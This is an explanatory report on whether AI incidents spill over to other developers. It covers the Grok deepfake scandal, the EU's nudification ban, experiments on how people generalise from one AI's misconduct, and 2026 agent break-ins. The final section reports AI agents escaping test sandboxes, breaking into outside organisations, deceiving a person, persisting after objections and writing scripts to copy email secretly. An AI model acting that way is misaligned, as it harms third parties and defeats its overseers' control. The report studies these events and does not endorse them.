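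California's inquiry followed soon after Ofcom's, according to *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* by the law firm CMS. French prosecutors were also looking into the affair, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January but restored access within weeks.

All these measures concerned X or its chatbot, and other developers' image tools were unaffected. In July 2025, too, many countries had acted against one company.

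### How the ban got into the AI Act

On 19 November 2025, five weeks before the scandal, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify the AI Act and make it cheaper for businesses to follow. The proposal did not ban tools that undress people, often called "nudification" apps or "nudifiers".

The European Parliament announced in mid-January, at the height of the scandal, that it would push for a ban. On 18 March its members backed the amended text in committee by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Eunews. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a political agreement on 7 May. The European Commission welcomed both the simpler rules and the ban in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, and the ban applied from 2 December.

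The Commission was not convinced at first that a ban was needed. When four members of the centre-right EPP group asked about one, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, replied that existing laws, starting with the DSA, were already enough to ensure a degree of compliance (Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*). By December she had changed her emphasis, saying when the ban took effect that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough".

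The evidence that Grok's images led to the ban is fairly good, although it comes mostly from politicians and reporters rather than from the law itself. AFP reported that the member states and Parliament used the revision of the AI Act to ban the practice after the Grok affair. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that people had perceived a "lacuna in the law" on deepfakes and saw the revision, known as the Omnibus, as a chance to address it. However, the Commission's notice on the day the ban took effect does not mention Grok.

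McNamara also had a political reason to stress the ban. The Omnibus gave companies more time to meet some of their obligations, which is awkward for a parliamentarian to defend. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, he called the law a way to extend certain deadlines while "strengthening protections where possible". The ban gave members who disliked the delays a reason to support the law. This may help explain why the ban passed so easily. But the Commission's original bill contained delays without a ban, so bargaining alone doesn't explain why the idea appeared in January.

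### What the ban requires

The law adds three provisions to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices (Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*). They concern sexual or intimate images of real people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban applies to:

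- providers that place a system on the EU market for the purpose of creating such content
- providers that place a system on the EU market without reasonable safety measures to prevent it
- deployers, meaning those who use an AI system, if they use one to create it

An app that advertises its ability to undress people is illegal because of its purpose. A general image generator has many legitimate uses, so it becomes illegal only if its provider fails to take precautions. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. The requirement to take precautions applies to every provider of a general image generator, including those whose systems have never undressed anyone.

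Providers that already filter sexual requests may need to do little more to comply, but nobody yet knows exactly how much is enough. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, so companies had to comply before they had final guidance.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban. Individuals can complain to them or go directly to court. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

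A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to test any law, but authorities will struggle to enforce this one against operators outside the EU. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, found in October that most of the harm occurred on small, often offshore sites. They urged the EU to extend the rules to "gateway" sites, which link to nudification tools without running them, and to the misuse of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and modify.

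### Questions for Google, Apple and Meta

On 2 December the Commission also sent requests for information under the DSA to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, since these companies can help users find banned apps they did not build. It asked whether nudification apps were available or spreading through their services and what they had done to prevent this. Such a request isn't a finding that a company has broken the law, as AFP noted in a report published by Noticias RCN as *Sistemas IA que generan o manipulan imágenes sexuales quedan prohibidos*.

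The Commission therefore questioned other companies only as distributors. It did not ask Google or Meta whether their own image generators could do what Grok had done.

The Commission was also interested in app stores before the Grok scandal. On 10 October 2025, hirado.hu's *Az Európai Bizottság vizsgálja a kiskorúak védelmére vonatkozó szabályok betartását* (2025) reported that the Commission had asked the Apple and Google stores how they handled the risk of users downloading harmful apps, including nudification apps. Google Search and Meta were new recipients in December, and the ban gave the Commission a stronger reason to ask. But it would probably have questioned the app stores again even without the Grok scandal.

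### Did other developers and countries follow?

No other major developer appears to have announced that it tightened its image generator because of Grok. Some may have had little to fix. Vergnolle cites a legal complaint alleging that xAI failed to implement "industry-standard guardrails", which would mean that rivals already had them. But the complaint gives only one side's account, and a developer that found a gap in its own filters could have closed it quietly. The makers of nudification apps had no reason to change voluntarily, because the images were their product.

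According to Shultz and colleagues, Britain and the United States now require platforms to remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours, whereas EU law sets no fixed deadline. The British and American rules apply regardless of which developer's AI made the image. Congress passed the American rule, the Take It Down Act, in spring 2025, before the Grok scandal, so it can't have been a response to Grok's images. The British rule is more recent and may be partly a response to the scandal, but it applies to platforms that host images, not to developers.

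By the time X restricted Grok, the British government had also announced that generating sexual images of people without their consent would become illegal. Prime Minister Keir Starmer called Grok "disgusting and shameful" in Parliament and said the government was prepared to strengthen the law further. Such an offence applies to the person who makes the image, whatever tool they use. Unlike the EU's ban, neither British measure would require a developer to build a safer image generator.

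### Did the EU need a new law?

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or should enforce the rules it already has. Her strongest evidence comes from the three annual risk reports that X had published, as the DSA requires. None of them mentioned Grok as a possible risk, although it was built into the platform. One report discussed child sexual abuse material and classed its spread as a "low risk item".

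Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and found that Grok comes in three variants, each of which is either part of X's service or a related system. On her reading, X should have assessed all of them, though it might argue that Grok is a separate product from another company. The Commission had already taken a similar view in July 2025, when its spokesman described Grok as integrated into X. If she is right, X neglected a duty that already applied to it, and the Commission could have challenged X over this before anyone used Grok to make an undressed image of a child.

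Vergnolle also blames choices within xAI. She cites reports that its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. In her view, the company removed Grok's safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. A new prohibition does little about a company that is willing to ignore existing ones. The maximum fines are also similar, at 6% of worldwide turnover under the DSA and 7% under the ban.

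The Commission's record so far supports her concern. Under the DSA it has opened more than a dozen cases since 2023 and made 20 preliminary findings of a breach, but it has fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The Commission answers that its decisions must hold up in court. X is now challenging its €120 million fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department asked to support that challenge, as Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. The fine followed a two-year investigation. At the same pace, a decision on Grok's images would come in early 2028.

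The objection is convincing for X but much less so for the rest of the market. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* points out that the DSA mainly addresses how content spreads on platforms. The DSA gives the Commission little power over a small website that undresses people in photographs and sends the results privately to the user. Shultz and colleagues add that EU rules apply only after the harm is done and depend on victims to find and report the images. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that 50 members, 46 of them women, were depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. Stricter enforcement against X would not have removed those pages.

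The ban therefore fills a real gap, but Grok was a poor example of it. Existing law covered the platform where the misconduct occurred, yet legislators responded with a rule that matters most for services the law had barely reached. Whether the rule works will depend on enforcement, the weakness Vergnolle identified.

### Why the July posts did not lead to a new rule

Several differences between the two Grok scandals could explain why only the images led to a general rule.

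| Possible explanation | July 2025 posts | Images of winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear illegality | Varied by country | Clear for images of children, and in many countries for adults |
| Identifiable victims | A few politicians and at least one X user | Large numbers of private individuals and public figures |
| A law open for amendment | No bill to amend the AI Act | The Digital Omnibus |
| Other tools doing the same | None known | Nudification apps |

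Authorities could act more easily because the images were clearly illegal. In July, Turkey and Poland had objected largely to insults against their leaders, and much of what Grok wrote then would be lawful in the United States. Few politicians would defend sexual images of children. But illegality alone is a weak reason for a new law, since it also supports Virkkunen's first answer that the existing rules were enough. To justify the ban, its supporters had to argue that the law should cover the tool as well as the image.

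Identifiable victims don't fully explain the rule, because the July posts had them too and nobody responded with a rule for all chatbots. There were far more victims in January. Bouchaud counted more than 350 public figures among the people in Grok's images, about a third of them political figures, so some legislators may have felt personally at risk. The audit by Shultz and colleagues can't have influenced legislators, because it came out after the law was in force.

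The timing of the Omnibus mattered more. The Commission normally has to propose an EU law before Parliament and the Council can amend it. They had no proposal on the AI Act to amend in July 2025, but in January they had the Omnibus, and members could add a ban to it even though the Commission doubted that one was necessary. Without the Omnibus, they would have had to persuade the Commission to propose a new law, and passing it would have taken much longer than the 16 weeks between Parliament's announcement and the May agreement.

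Legislators had more than Grok to regulate, because nudification apps were numerous and already on the Commission's list of concerns. After Grok's July posts praising Hitler, a rule for all chatbots would have had one obvious target, since xAI blamed instructions that only Grok had received and no rival was known to have posted similar praise. Part of the ban is not spillover, since nudification apps lost their legal market for what they did themselves. Only the duty to have safeguards falls on providers whose systems had not misbehaved.

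The apps and the Omnibus alone weren't enough to bring about a ban. In November 2025 the Commission left one out of the Omnibus, the bill that later carried it, even though it knew about the apps and had asked Apple and Google about them the month before. Parliament demanded a ban only after Grok's images had spread widely on X. Without the images, the Omnibus would probably have passed with no ban. The images would probably have led only to more investigations of X if the Omnibus hadn't already been under way.

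## Do people judge all AI systems by the conduct of one?

Ordinary people seem to generalise more readily than officials and rival companies, who mostly confined their reactions to the developer at fault. In several experiments, participants who read about one AI system's misconduct or mistake expected worse of other AI systems, and they usually generalised more than participants who read the same story about a human. But the systems in these stories had no well-known names, and the researchers measured opinions straight after the reading. The results are good evidence that a low opinion can spread from one AI system to others, but much weaker evidence that restrictions would spread in the same way.

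### The assistant that sabotaged its office

Manoli and colleagues ran two online experiments with American participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance result as a predicted one.

Each participant read a short story about an assistant that does calculations, searches for information and writes summaries in an office with an important deadline. In the immoral version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software onto company equipment so that it can blame the damage for falling behind. This disrupts its coworkers' work, and many of them are scolded for poor performance. In the neutral version, the assistant downloads specialised software by the standard procedure and the day passes normally.

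Participants then rated the assistant and the group it belonged to on three scales from 1 to 7. The most important here is "negative moral agency", the average of six questions about how likely someone is to do wrong, for instance to break the law after an authority figure has forbidden it. The other two scales covered how likely the assistant was to do good and how much moral consideration it deserved.

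In Study 1 the assistant had no name. Some participants read that it was a chatbot and others that it was a human personal assistant, and they then rated chatbot assistants or human assistants in general. In Study 2 the researchers named the assistant Ezal, which people in a pilot study had found neither strongly human nor strongly artificial. Every participant rated both "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". The table gives the ratings for negative moral agency.

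| Who was in the story | Rise in the assistant's own rating after sabotage | Group | Group's rating, neutral story | Group's rating, sabotage | Rise for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot (Study 1) | 1.90 | Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human (Study 1) | 2.63 | Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| Ezal, an AI (Study 2) | 2.79 | All AIs | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Ezal, a human (Study 2) | 2.88 | All humans | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

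One chatbot's sabotage made participants think worse of chatbot assistants in general, but one human assistant's sabotage also made them think worse of human assistants. Opinion worsened by 0.37 points more for chatbots, but a difference of that size could be chance. The difference between AIs and humans was much clearer in Study 2, where the rating of all AIs rose about 39% as much as the artificial Ezal's, while the rating of all humans rose about 3% as much as the human Ezal's.

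The 1.10-point effect on AIs in general is large for a short story. Judging by the published standard errors, it is about 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers vary). Participants also thought that AIs in general deserved less moral consideration after the sabotage, with a rating of 3.65 compared with 4.28. The corresponding fall for humans, from 6.59 to 6.34, could have been due to chance.

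The title of *The AI Double Standard* refers to how much opinions changed, not to the final ratings. After reading about an AI's sabotage, participants were more suspicious of AIs in general, but they still thought humans more likely to do wrong. They rated AIs in general at 3.61, while others who read a story in which nobody did anything wrong rated humans in general at 4.05.

A grim story might make readers think worse of everyone. All participants in Study 2 rated both groups, so the researchers could control for this effect, and the spillover to AIs remained.

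The exclusions are a bigger concern. The researchers recruited 866 people for each experiment and dropped 139 from Study 1 and 182 from Study 2, mostly for failing a reading check that asked whether the assistant was a human or an AI. The paper gives the remaining number in Study 1 as 727 in one place and 720 in another. The remaining participants were probably more attentive than the average news reader. The group that read about a well-behaved human was the smallest in both experiments, perhaps because some readers assumed an assistant that "does math calculations" was a machine.

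Manoli and colleagues did not test whether the effect lasts, so it is unclear whether participants would still think worse of AIs even a day later. They suggest following up weeks or months later, and running experiments with familiar products such as ChatGPT.

### Benefit calculations by algorithm

Longoni, Cian and Kyung, in *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), studied mistakes rather than malice. Their 13 preregistered studies, with 3,724 participants in total, were mostly about government agencies that used an algorithm to make decisions about citizens. Participants generalised an algorithm's failure more widely than a person's.

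In Study 1a, which used the usual design, 205 participants read an article, adapted from a real one, about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. The state had allowed her 56 hours of home care a week, but a recalculation in 2016 cut this to 32 without explanation. Half the participants read that an algorithm had made the cut, and half read that a person had. The first group then rated how likely another algorithm was to miscalculate disability benefits in Kentucky, and the second group rated how likely another person was to do so. On a scale from 1 to 7, the ratings averaged 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

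Longoni and colleagues base their explanation on research into how people think about social groups. People tend to see members of an outgroup, a group they don't belong to, as more alike than members of their own group. If they regard AI systems as an outgroup, they will take one system's failure as evidence about the others, but a human clerk's failure mainly as evidence about that clerk. In a preliminary survey, 300 people rated how far various agents belonged to the same group as themselves. Humans scored 5.34 out of 7 and algorithms 1.86.

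In Study 2, participants rated how similar such algorithms, or such employees, were to one another. Algorithms scored 5.60 and employees 4.46, and this difference statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap in expected errors. However, participants rated similarity after predicting the second failure, so some may have called the algorithms alike to justify their prediction. People who did well on a 16-question test of AI knowledge generalised as much as people who did badly, and so did a separate sample of people trained or working in technology.

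Longoni and colleagues then looked for conditions that would weaken the effect. The table shows participants' ratings of how likely another mistake was, with higher numbers meaning more likely.

| Study and condition | Another algorithm | Another person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.48 |
| 1b, social security, nationally representative sample | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.51 |
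| 1c, fraud checks, technology experts | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.52 |
| 2, unemployment benefits | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.67 |
| 3, no extra information | 5.28 | 4.39 | 0.89 |
| 3, participants learn that the systems differ | 4.64 | 4.45 | 0.19 |
| 5, the algorithm decides alone | 5.39 | 4.60 | 0.79 |
| 5, the algorithm assists a person who decides | 4.30 | 4.60 | −0.30 |

In Study 3, some participants read that states hire different contractors, so their algorithms have little in common. The remaining gap of 0.19 could be due to chance. This is the best evidence for the outgroup explanation, because a general dislike of algorithms would have persisted despite the extra information. But the text also told participants that it would be hard to put these algorithms in one homogeneous group, which comes close to telling them the answer. A developer could not honestly say the same of chatbots, since many of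 them learn from similar data by similar methods.

The gap also disappeared in Study 5 when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision. This remedy suits a benefits office better than a chatbot, because nobody reviews a chatbot's answers before users see them. In Study 4, participants who were more uncomfortable with new technology generalised more, and the effect was detectable only among those who scored above 3.17 on a five-point discomfort scale. The average participant scored 3.41, so a large minority probably showed little or no effect.

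None of these comparisons included a group that read about no failure. They show that participants expected more mistakes from a second algorithm than from a second person, but not how much the first failure changed their minds, since they may already have expected algorithms to do worse. Longoni and colleagues partly addressed this by telling participants in several studies that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are inaccurate on average, and the gap remained. Manoli and colleagues included a neutral story for comparison, so their work is better evidence that misconduct by one system changes opinions of other systems.

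### Other experiments and a rival explanation

The two research teams agree that AI failures spill over, but they disagree on whether human failures spill over less when the groups are equally narrow. Longoni and colleagues found a difference between algorithms and people doing the same job. In their Study 1, Manoli and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between chatbot and human assistants. But the gap was in the same direction, and at 0.37 points it wasn't far below the 0.48 in the Arkansas study, so this is at most a weak failure to replicate.

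In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026), Dai, Wang and colleagues tested the effect again in four experiments. They found that people generalised more broadly from AI errors than from comparable human errors in each context. They explain this differently from Longoni and colleagues, arguing that people think AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors, and so expect the same errors to recur.

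If people generalise because they think all chatbots are alike, a developer whose rival has just had a scandal should stress how its own chatbot differs. If they generalise because they think chatbots can't learn, it should show that it finds and corrects faults, and a quick, visible repair by the rival would help all developers. The second explanation fits a 2021 finding by Berger and others, cited by Longoni and colleagues, that people who have seen an algorithm err lose more confidence in it than in a human adviser, unless the algorithm can learn.

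Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, studied whether one algorithm's poor performance makes people avoid unrelated ones. According to Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, participants who had worked with several algorithms were less willing to use the others if one had done badly. Willingness to use an algorithm is closer to behaviour than a rating of somebody else's benefits office.

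Biswas and colleagues measured how quickly people change their opinion of an AI system. Their 240 participants used a simulated assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and could accept its answers or rely on themselves. The researchers had fixed its accuracy on each job in advance. After each answer, participants could revise their estimate of that accuracy, and the researchers compared these revisions with Bayes' rule, the formula for how far evidence should change a belief. Participants moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule. Because the experiment used a single system, it can't show whether opinions of one system spread to others.

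Suppose a user believes an assistant is right 80% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen it answer eight out of ten questions correctly. The assistant then gets only five of the next ten right. She should now count 13 right answers out of 20 and lower her estimate to 65%. If she adjusts only half as much as she should, her estimate falls to 72.5%.

Some of that change carries over to the next task. Participants whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. The user in the example, who has lowered her estimate by 7.5 points, would start the next task only 2 or 3 points lower than otherwise. If opinions carry over between different companies' chatbots in the same way, a modest disappointment with one would barely affect the others. A major scandal could have a stronger effect, since earlier studies have found that a few visible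 errors can lower trust in an algorithm more than Bayes' rule would justify.

### Do people lump named chatbots together?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether misconduct by one well-known commercial chatbot lowers people's opinion of another. The closest evidence concerns hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants reported that such experiences had not changed their trust in language models, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one. One participant now felt insecure about "every answer AI has ever given me", which is an example of spillover, while another wondered whether to give up ChatGPT altogether, which is a reaction to one product. The changes in trust were self-reported, and the study had no comparison group of people who had not encountered hallucinations.

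People distinguish between named chatbots when asked to. According to EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead*, consumers rank ChatGPT and Gemini as the most accurate, followed by Claude. Users who already think chatbots differ may react like the participants in Study 3 of Longoni and colleagues who had read that the algorithms were dissimilar. If so, experiments with nameless algorithms overstate how much a scandal at one chatbot company damages the others.

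People have probably become more familiar with AI, too. Longoni and colleagues published online in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and the participants in Study 1 of Manoli and colleagues reported only moderate direct contact with AI, 2.32 on a scale from 0 (never) to 5 (daily). Manoli and colleagues suspect that people lump AIs together partly because they lack the experience to tell them apart. If so, the effect should weaken as people use more chatbots, unless the chatbots share the same faults.

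### What polls can detect

An opinion poll could show whether an incident has changed the views of people who never took part in an experiment. But sampling error and timing make ordinary polls too imprecise to link a shift in trust to one chatbot scandal.

If a pollster asks 1,000 people whether they trust AI before an incident and another 1,000 afterwards, and opinion is evenly split, chance alone can produce a difference of up to about 4.4 percentage points between the polls at the usual 95% confidence level. Suppose a quarter of the public hears about the incident and trust in that quarter falls by 5 points. Trust in the whole population then falls by 1.25 points, and the pollster would need more than 12,000 people in each poll to detect it. An unchanged poll result is therefore poor evidence that no spillover occurred.

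A larger shift would be hard to attribute to one cause. If a poll were repeated every June, both of Grok's scandals, the posts of July 2025 and the sexualised images of the following winter, would fall between the same two rounds, along with a year of news about jobs and new models. The Sydney conversations took place while ChatGPT was becoming a household name and Google was announcing Bard. To isolate the effect of one incident, a pollster would have to ask about several companies shortly before and after it. An equal fall in trust in Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini would suggest spillover, while a fall for Grok alone would be a judgement about xAI.

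### Investors and customers

After an AI failure, investors may sell shares in rival companies because they fear the same fault there, or buy them because they expect customers to switch. Economists distinguish these reactions with an event study. They estimate how the rivals' shares would normally have moved with the market, subtract that from the actual movement around the incident, and check whether the difference is positive or negative.

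This method is hard to apply to the chatbot incidents. xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic were all privately held at the time of Grok's posts in 2025, so they had no daily share price to study. Google and Microsoft are so large that the effect of a chatbot's troubles on their share prices may be hard to separate from that of other news. The fall in Alphabet's shares after the Gemini images is an exception, but the reported worry was about Google alone.

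Longoni and colleagues describe research on consumer brands by Roehm and Tybout, who found that a scandal spreads to other brands if the company is typical of its industry or the fault concerns something typical of that industry. A scandal over Burger King's meat, for instance, can hurt Wendy's. If the same is true of AI, a chatbot that invents facts should hurt other chatbots, since all of them do it at times, while Grok's praise of Hitler should hurt them much less.

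Guilt by association is also more likely between companies that share an industry, a country of origin, a type of organisation or a market position, and the leading American labs share most of these. *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI* (Wang and Laufer, 2026) extends this research to companies that use generative AI.

People also seem to generalise less from a failure when they blame a company rather than an algorithm. In Study 7 of Longoni and colleagues, 299 participants read that an algorithm, a person or a brand had miscalculated unemployment benefits, then rated how likely another of the same kind was to fail. The rating was 5.14 for the second algorithm, 4.46 for the second person and 4.21 for the second brand. Participants thought that people, not algorithms, had made the brand's decisions.

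Earlier work by Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, also cited there, found that customers judge a brand less harshly when an algorithm caused the harm than when a person did. If both results hold, a company that blames its algorithm protects its own reputation and shifts some of the damage to other companies' algorithms. Much of the reporting on Grok instead concerned Musk and the instructions his staff had written, which may have protected other chatbots.

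Evidence on what customers actually do is scarce. IBTimes UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam* reported that rivals gained attention after ChatGPT crashed on 10 June 2025, so one company's trouble can help its rivals. But an outage drives users away whatever they think of the product's conduct, and attention may not lead to lasting use.

### From a low opinion to a restriction

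Longoni and colleagues came closest to measuring action when they asked participants whether they would apply for public services. In Study 6a, a nationally representative sample of 299 Americans read about errors that either an algorithm or a person had made with disability benefits in Michigan, then imagined needing such benefits in their own state. On a scale from 1 (likely to apply) to 7 (unlikely), those who read about an algorithm averaged 3.15 and those who read about a person averaged 2.63. Reading about the algorithm's errors made people more reluctant, but on average they still leaned towards applying. Similar studies about financial assistance for families and about consumer protection services found larger gaps, of 1.04 and 0.80 points.

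Spillover accounts for only part of this reluctance. In all three studies, participants' expectation that the second algorithm would make mistakes explained between 24% and 30% of the gap. The rest may reflect a preference for a human decision, which participants might have had without reading about any failure. Participants were also responding to an imagined need, and someone who can't pay the rent may apply whether a person or an algorithm decides.

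Neither Manoli and colleagues nor Longoni and colleagues asked whether the government should restrict other AI systems. A participant who raises their rating of all AIs from 2.51 to 3.61 on a scale of immorality may want strict rules for every developer or no change at all. Institutions can also act against such opinions, as the Pentagon did when it kept its contract with xAI after Grok's antisemitic posts.

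Longoni and colleagues mention one case in which customers took action against several companies. The electronics retailer Best Buy hired a firm called The Retail Equation, whose algorithm scored shoppers and limited what they could return. It wrongly barred many customers, who became angry with Best Buy, and the resulting class action also named other companies that had automated their refund policies. The case may not show spillover from one algorithm to others, because those companies may also have turned away honest customers, in which case the plaintiffs were suing each company for its own conduct.

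## Did reactions spread further when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

Manoli and colleagues had to invent an AI assistant that sabotages other people's computers, but in 2026 real AI systems broke into the computers of outside organisations. The reaction spread further than it had after any chatbot scandal. In July OpenAI announced that its AI system had attacked another company. Within three months Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed break-ins by their models, six companies had signed an accord at the White House, and US officials had told every AI developer to report such incidents. But the demands with legal force went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both had incidents, and the measures that covered every developer carried no stated penalty.

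### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot answers in a conversation, and a person decides what to do with the answer. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task itself, in many steps, by running programs, opening websites or filling in forms. Sydney threatened to blackmail a philosopher but had no way of doing it. An agent with internet access can do damage before anyone has read its output.

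People also supervise agents less closely. Chris Painter is president of METR, a non-profit that works with AI labs to study their models. He told a Senate hearing in September that agents can complete tasks that would take human experts days. He also warned that agents work so fast, and do so much, that people often can't supervise them in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Companies therefore rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

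The 2026 incidents resemble the behaviour of a misaligned system more closely than any chatbot scandal did. Tay repeated what hostile users typed, and xAI blamed Grok's praise of Hitler on old instructions. The 2026 agents took a series of steps towards a goal, including some that their developers had not asked for and later disowned.

During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious software. It continued after people objected, and Anthropic admitted in October that it had struggled to make it stop, even after telling the model it was dealing with real people. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) recounts this and most of the other disclosures.

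The resemblance is limited because the developers set the goals. In most of the serious cases, they had told a model to break into a simulated target, and it attacked a real one. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI called its models' actions a by-product of their attempts to solve a cybersecurity test. Industry critics quoted by the Associated Press blame security lapses at the companies. On that view, a model in a hacking exercise will attack whatever it can reach, and whoever left real systems within reach is at fault.

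Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who cited Sydney before the Senate in 2023, sees a more serious problem. He said in November that OpenAI had let the agents out and had also lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure to them. The two views are compatible. A lapse explains how the models reached real systems, but not why Mythos 5 continued after Anthropic had told it that the people were real.

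### Hugging Face and the disclosures that followed

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents left the isolated environment where they were taking a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face reported an intrusion within days, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its system had caused what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident".

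Russell thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the test answers. METR, which OpenAI allowed to investigate, concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scoring worked. Either way, the agents were trying to do well on a test, and no person had told them to attack Hugging Face.

Other developers soon had incidents of their own to report.

| Disclosed (2026) | Developer | What its models had done | How the incident came out |
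|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face had already reported an intrusion |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Broke into three organisations during tests | Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs |
| 5 August | Meta | Broke into a company during a test | Meta disclosed it after Anthropic had reported the same fault in the test set-up |
| 18 September | Google | Broke into three companies in May | The Wall Street Journal asked |
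| 24 September | OpenAI | Entered an Australian health statistics portal in June | Australia's prime minister announced it |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Used several US government websites in unexpected ways | OpenAI reviewed its agents' behaviour |
| 9 October | Anthropic | Sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police and 20 visa applications to the State Department | Anthropic found the cases in late September and told the government |
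| 23 October | Anthropic | Deceived a person during the British test | Anthropic held an internal review |
| 18 November | OpenAI | Wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly, but never ran them | OpenAI reported it |

OpenAI's announcement very probably prompted Anthropic's, though the only evidence is the timing and the similarity of the events. Nine days after OpenAI's scandal, Anthropic published the results of a search through 141,000 old test runs for the same kind of event. For Meta, there is also a statement from Irregular, the start-up that ran the tests, that Meta's case involved the problem Anthropic had disclosed the week before.

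Google was slower to disclose. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the company waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for a comment. That would mean Google knew by late July, about when Anthropic published its findings, so Anthropic's report may have led Google to investigate.

OpenAI also kept some of its incidents from the people affected. It waited a month after discovering the Australian breach to tell the government, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long, and OpenAI apologised. Albanese said no personal information had been exposed, since the portal held only aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies.

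These disclosures are the clearest case so far of one developer's incident changing what others did. After Grok praised Hitler, no rival is known to have announced even a review of its own chatbot. However, the disclosures themselves imposed no restrictions, and each company that made one invited scrutiny of its own conduct.

### A shared testing contractor

Irregular ran the tests in which models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside organisations. In Anthropic's case, a configuration error at Irregular gave the Claude models real internet access when they should have been working in a simulation, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Meta also blamed a configuration error in Irregular's testing. So one contractor's mistake probably accounts for several of the break-ins and largely explains why they were similar. Similarly, the chatbots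 that worried Senator Bennet in 2023 all depended on OpenAI's technology.

The contractor doesn't explain OpenAI's case, in which agents escaped an environment meant to contain them, or why the Claude models behaved differently from one another once they had access. Hindustan Times describes four cases that Anthropic disclosed between July and September. One model read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed. Another mistook a real business for its fictional target, took user data and deleted records. A third compromised unrelated accounts and then backed off. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed.

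Agents had also misbehaved before July without anything like this reaction. In December 2025, researchers working with ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, noted that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency and open unauthorised network connections. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported incidents, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up from the previous peak of 10.5 in March. That increase of about 8% can't explain why governments reacted so much more strongly in the autumn than in the spring. The Hugging Face case gave governments a named victim and a developer that admitted responsibility.

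### Which developers paused

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted work on new models. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The pause affected models it was preparing for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

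Anthropic stopped cybersecurity tests by outside organisations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It announced this on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got around a restriction on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India, the company said it would suspend all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. On 28 September it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. OpenAI was holding back models that had not attacked anyone, whereas Microsoft had kept adding Sydney to more products in 2023 even as it limited the chatbot.

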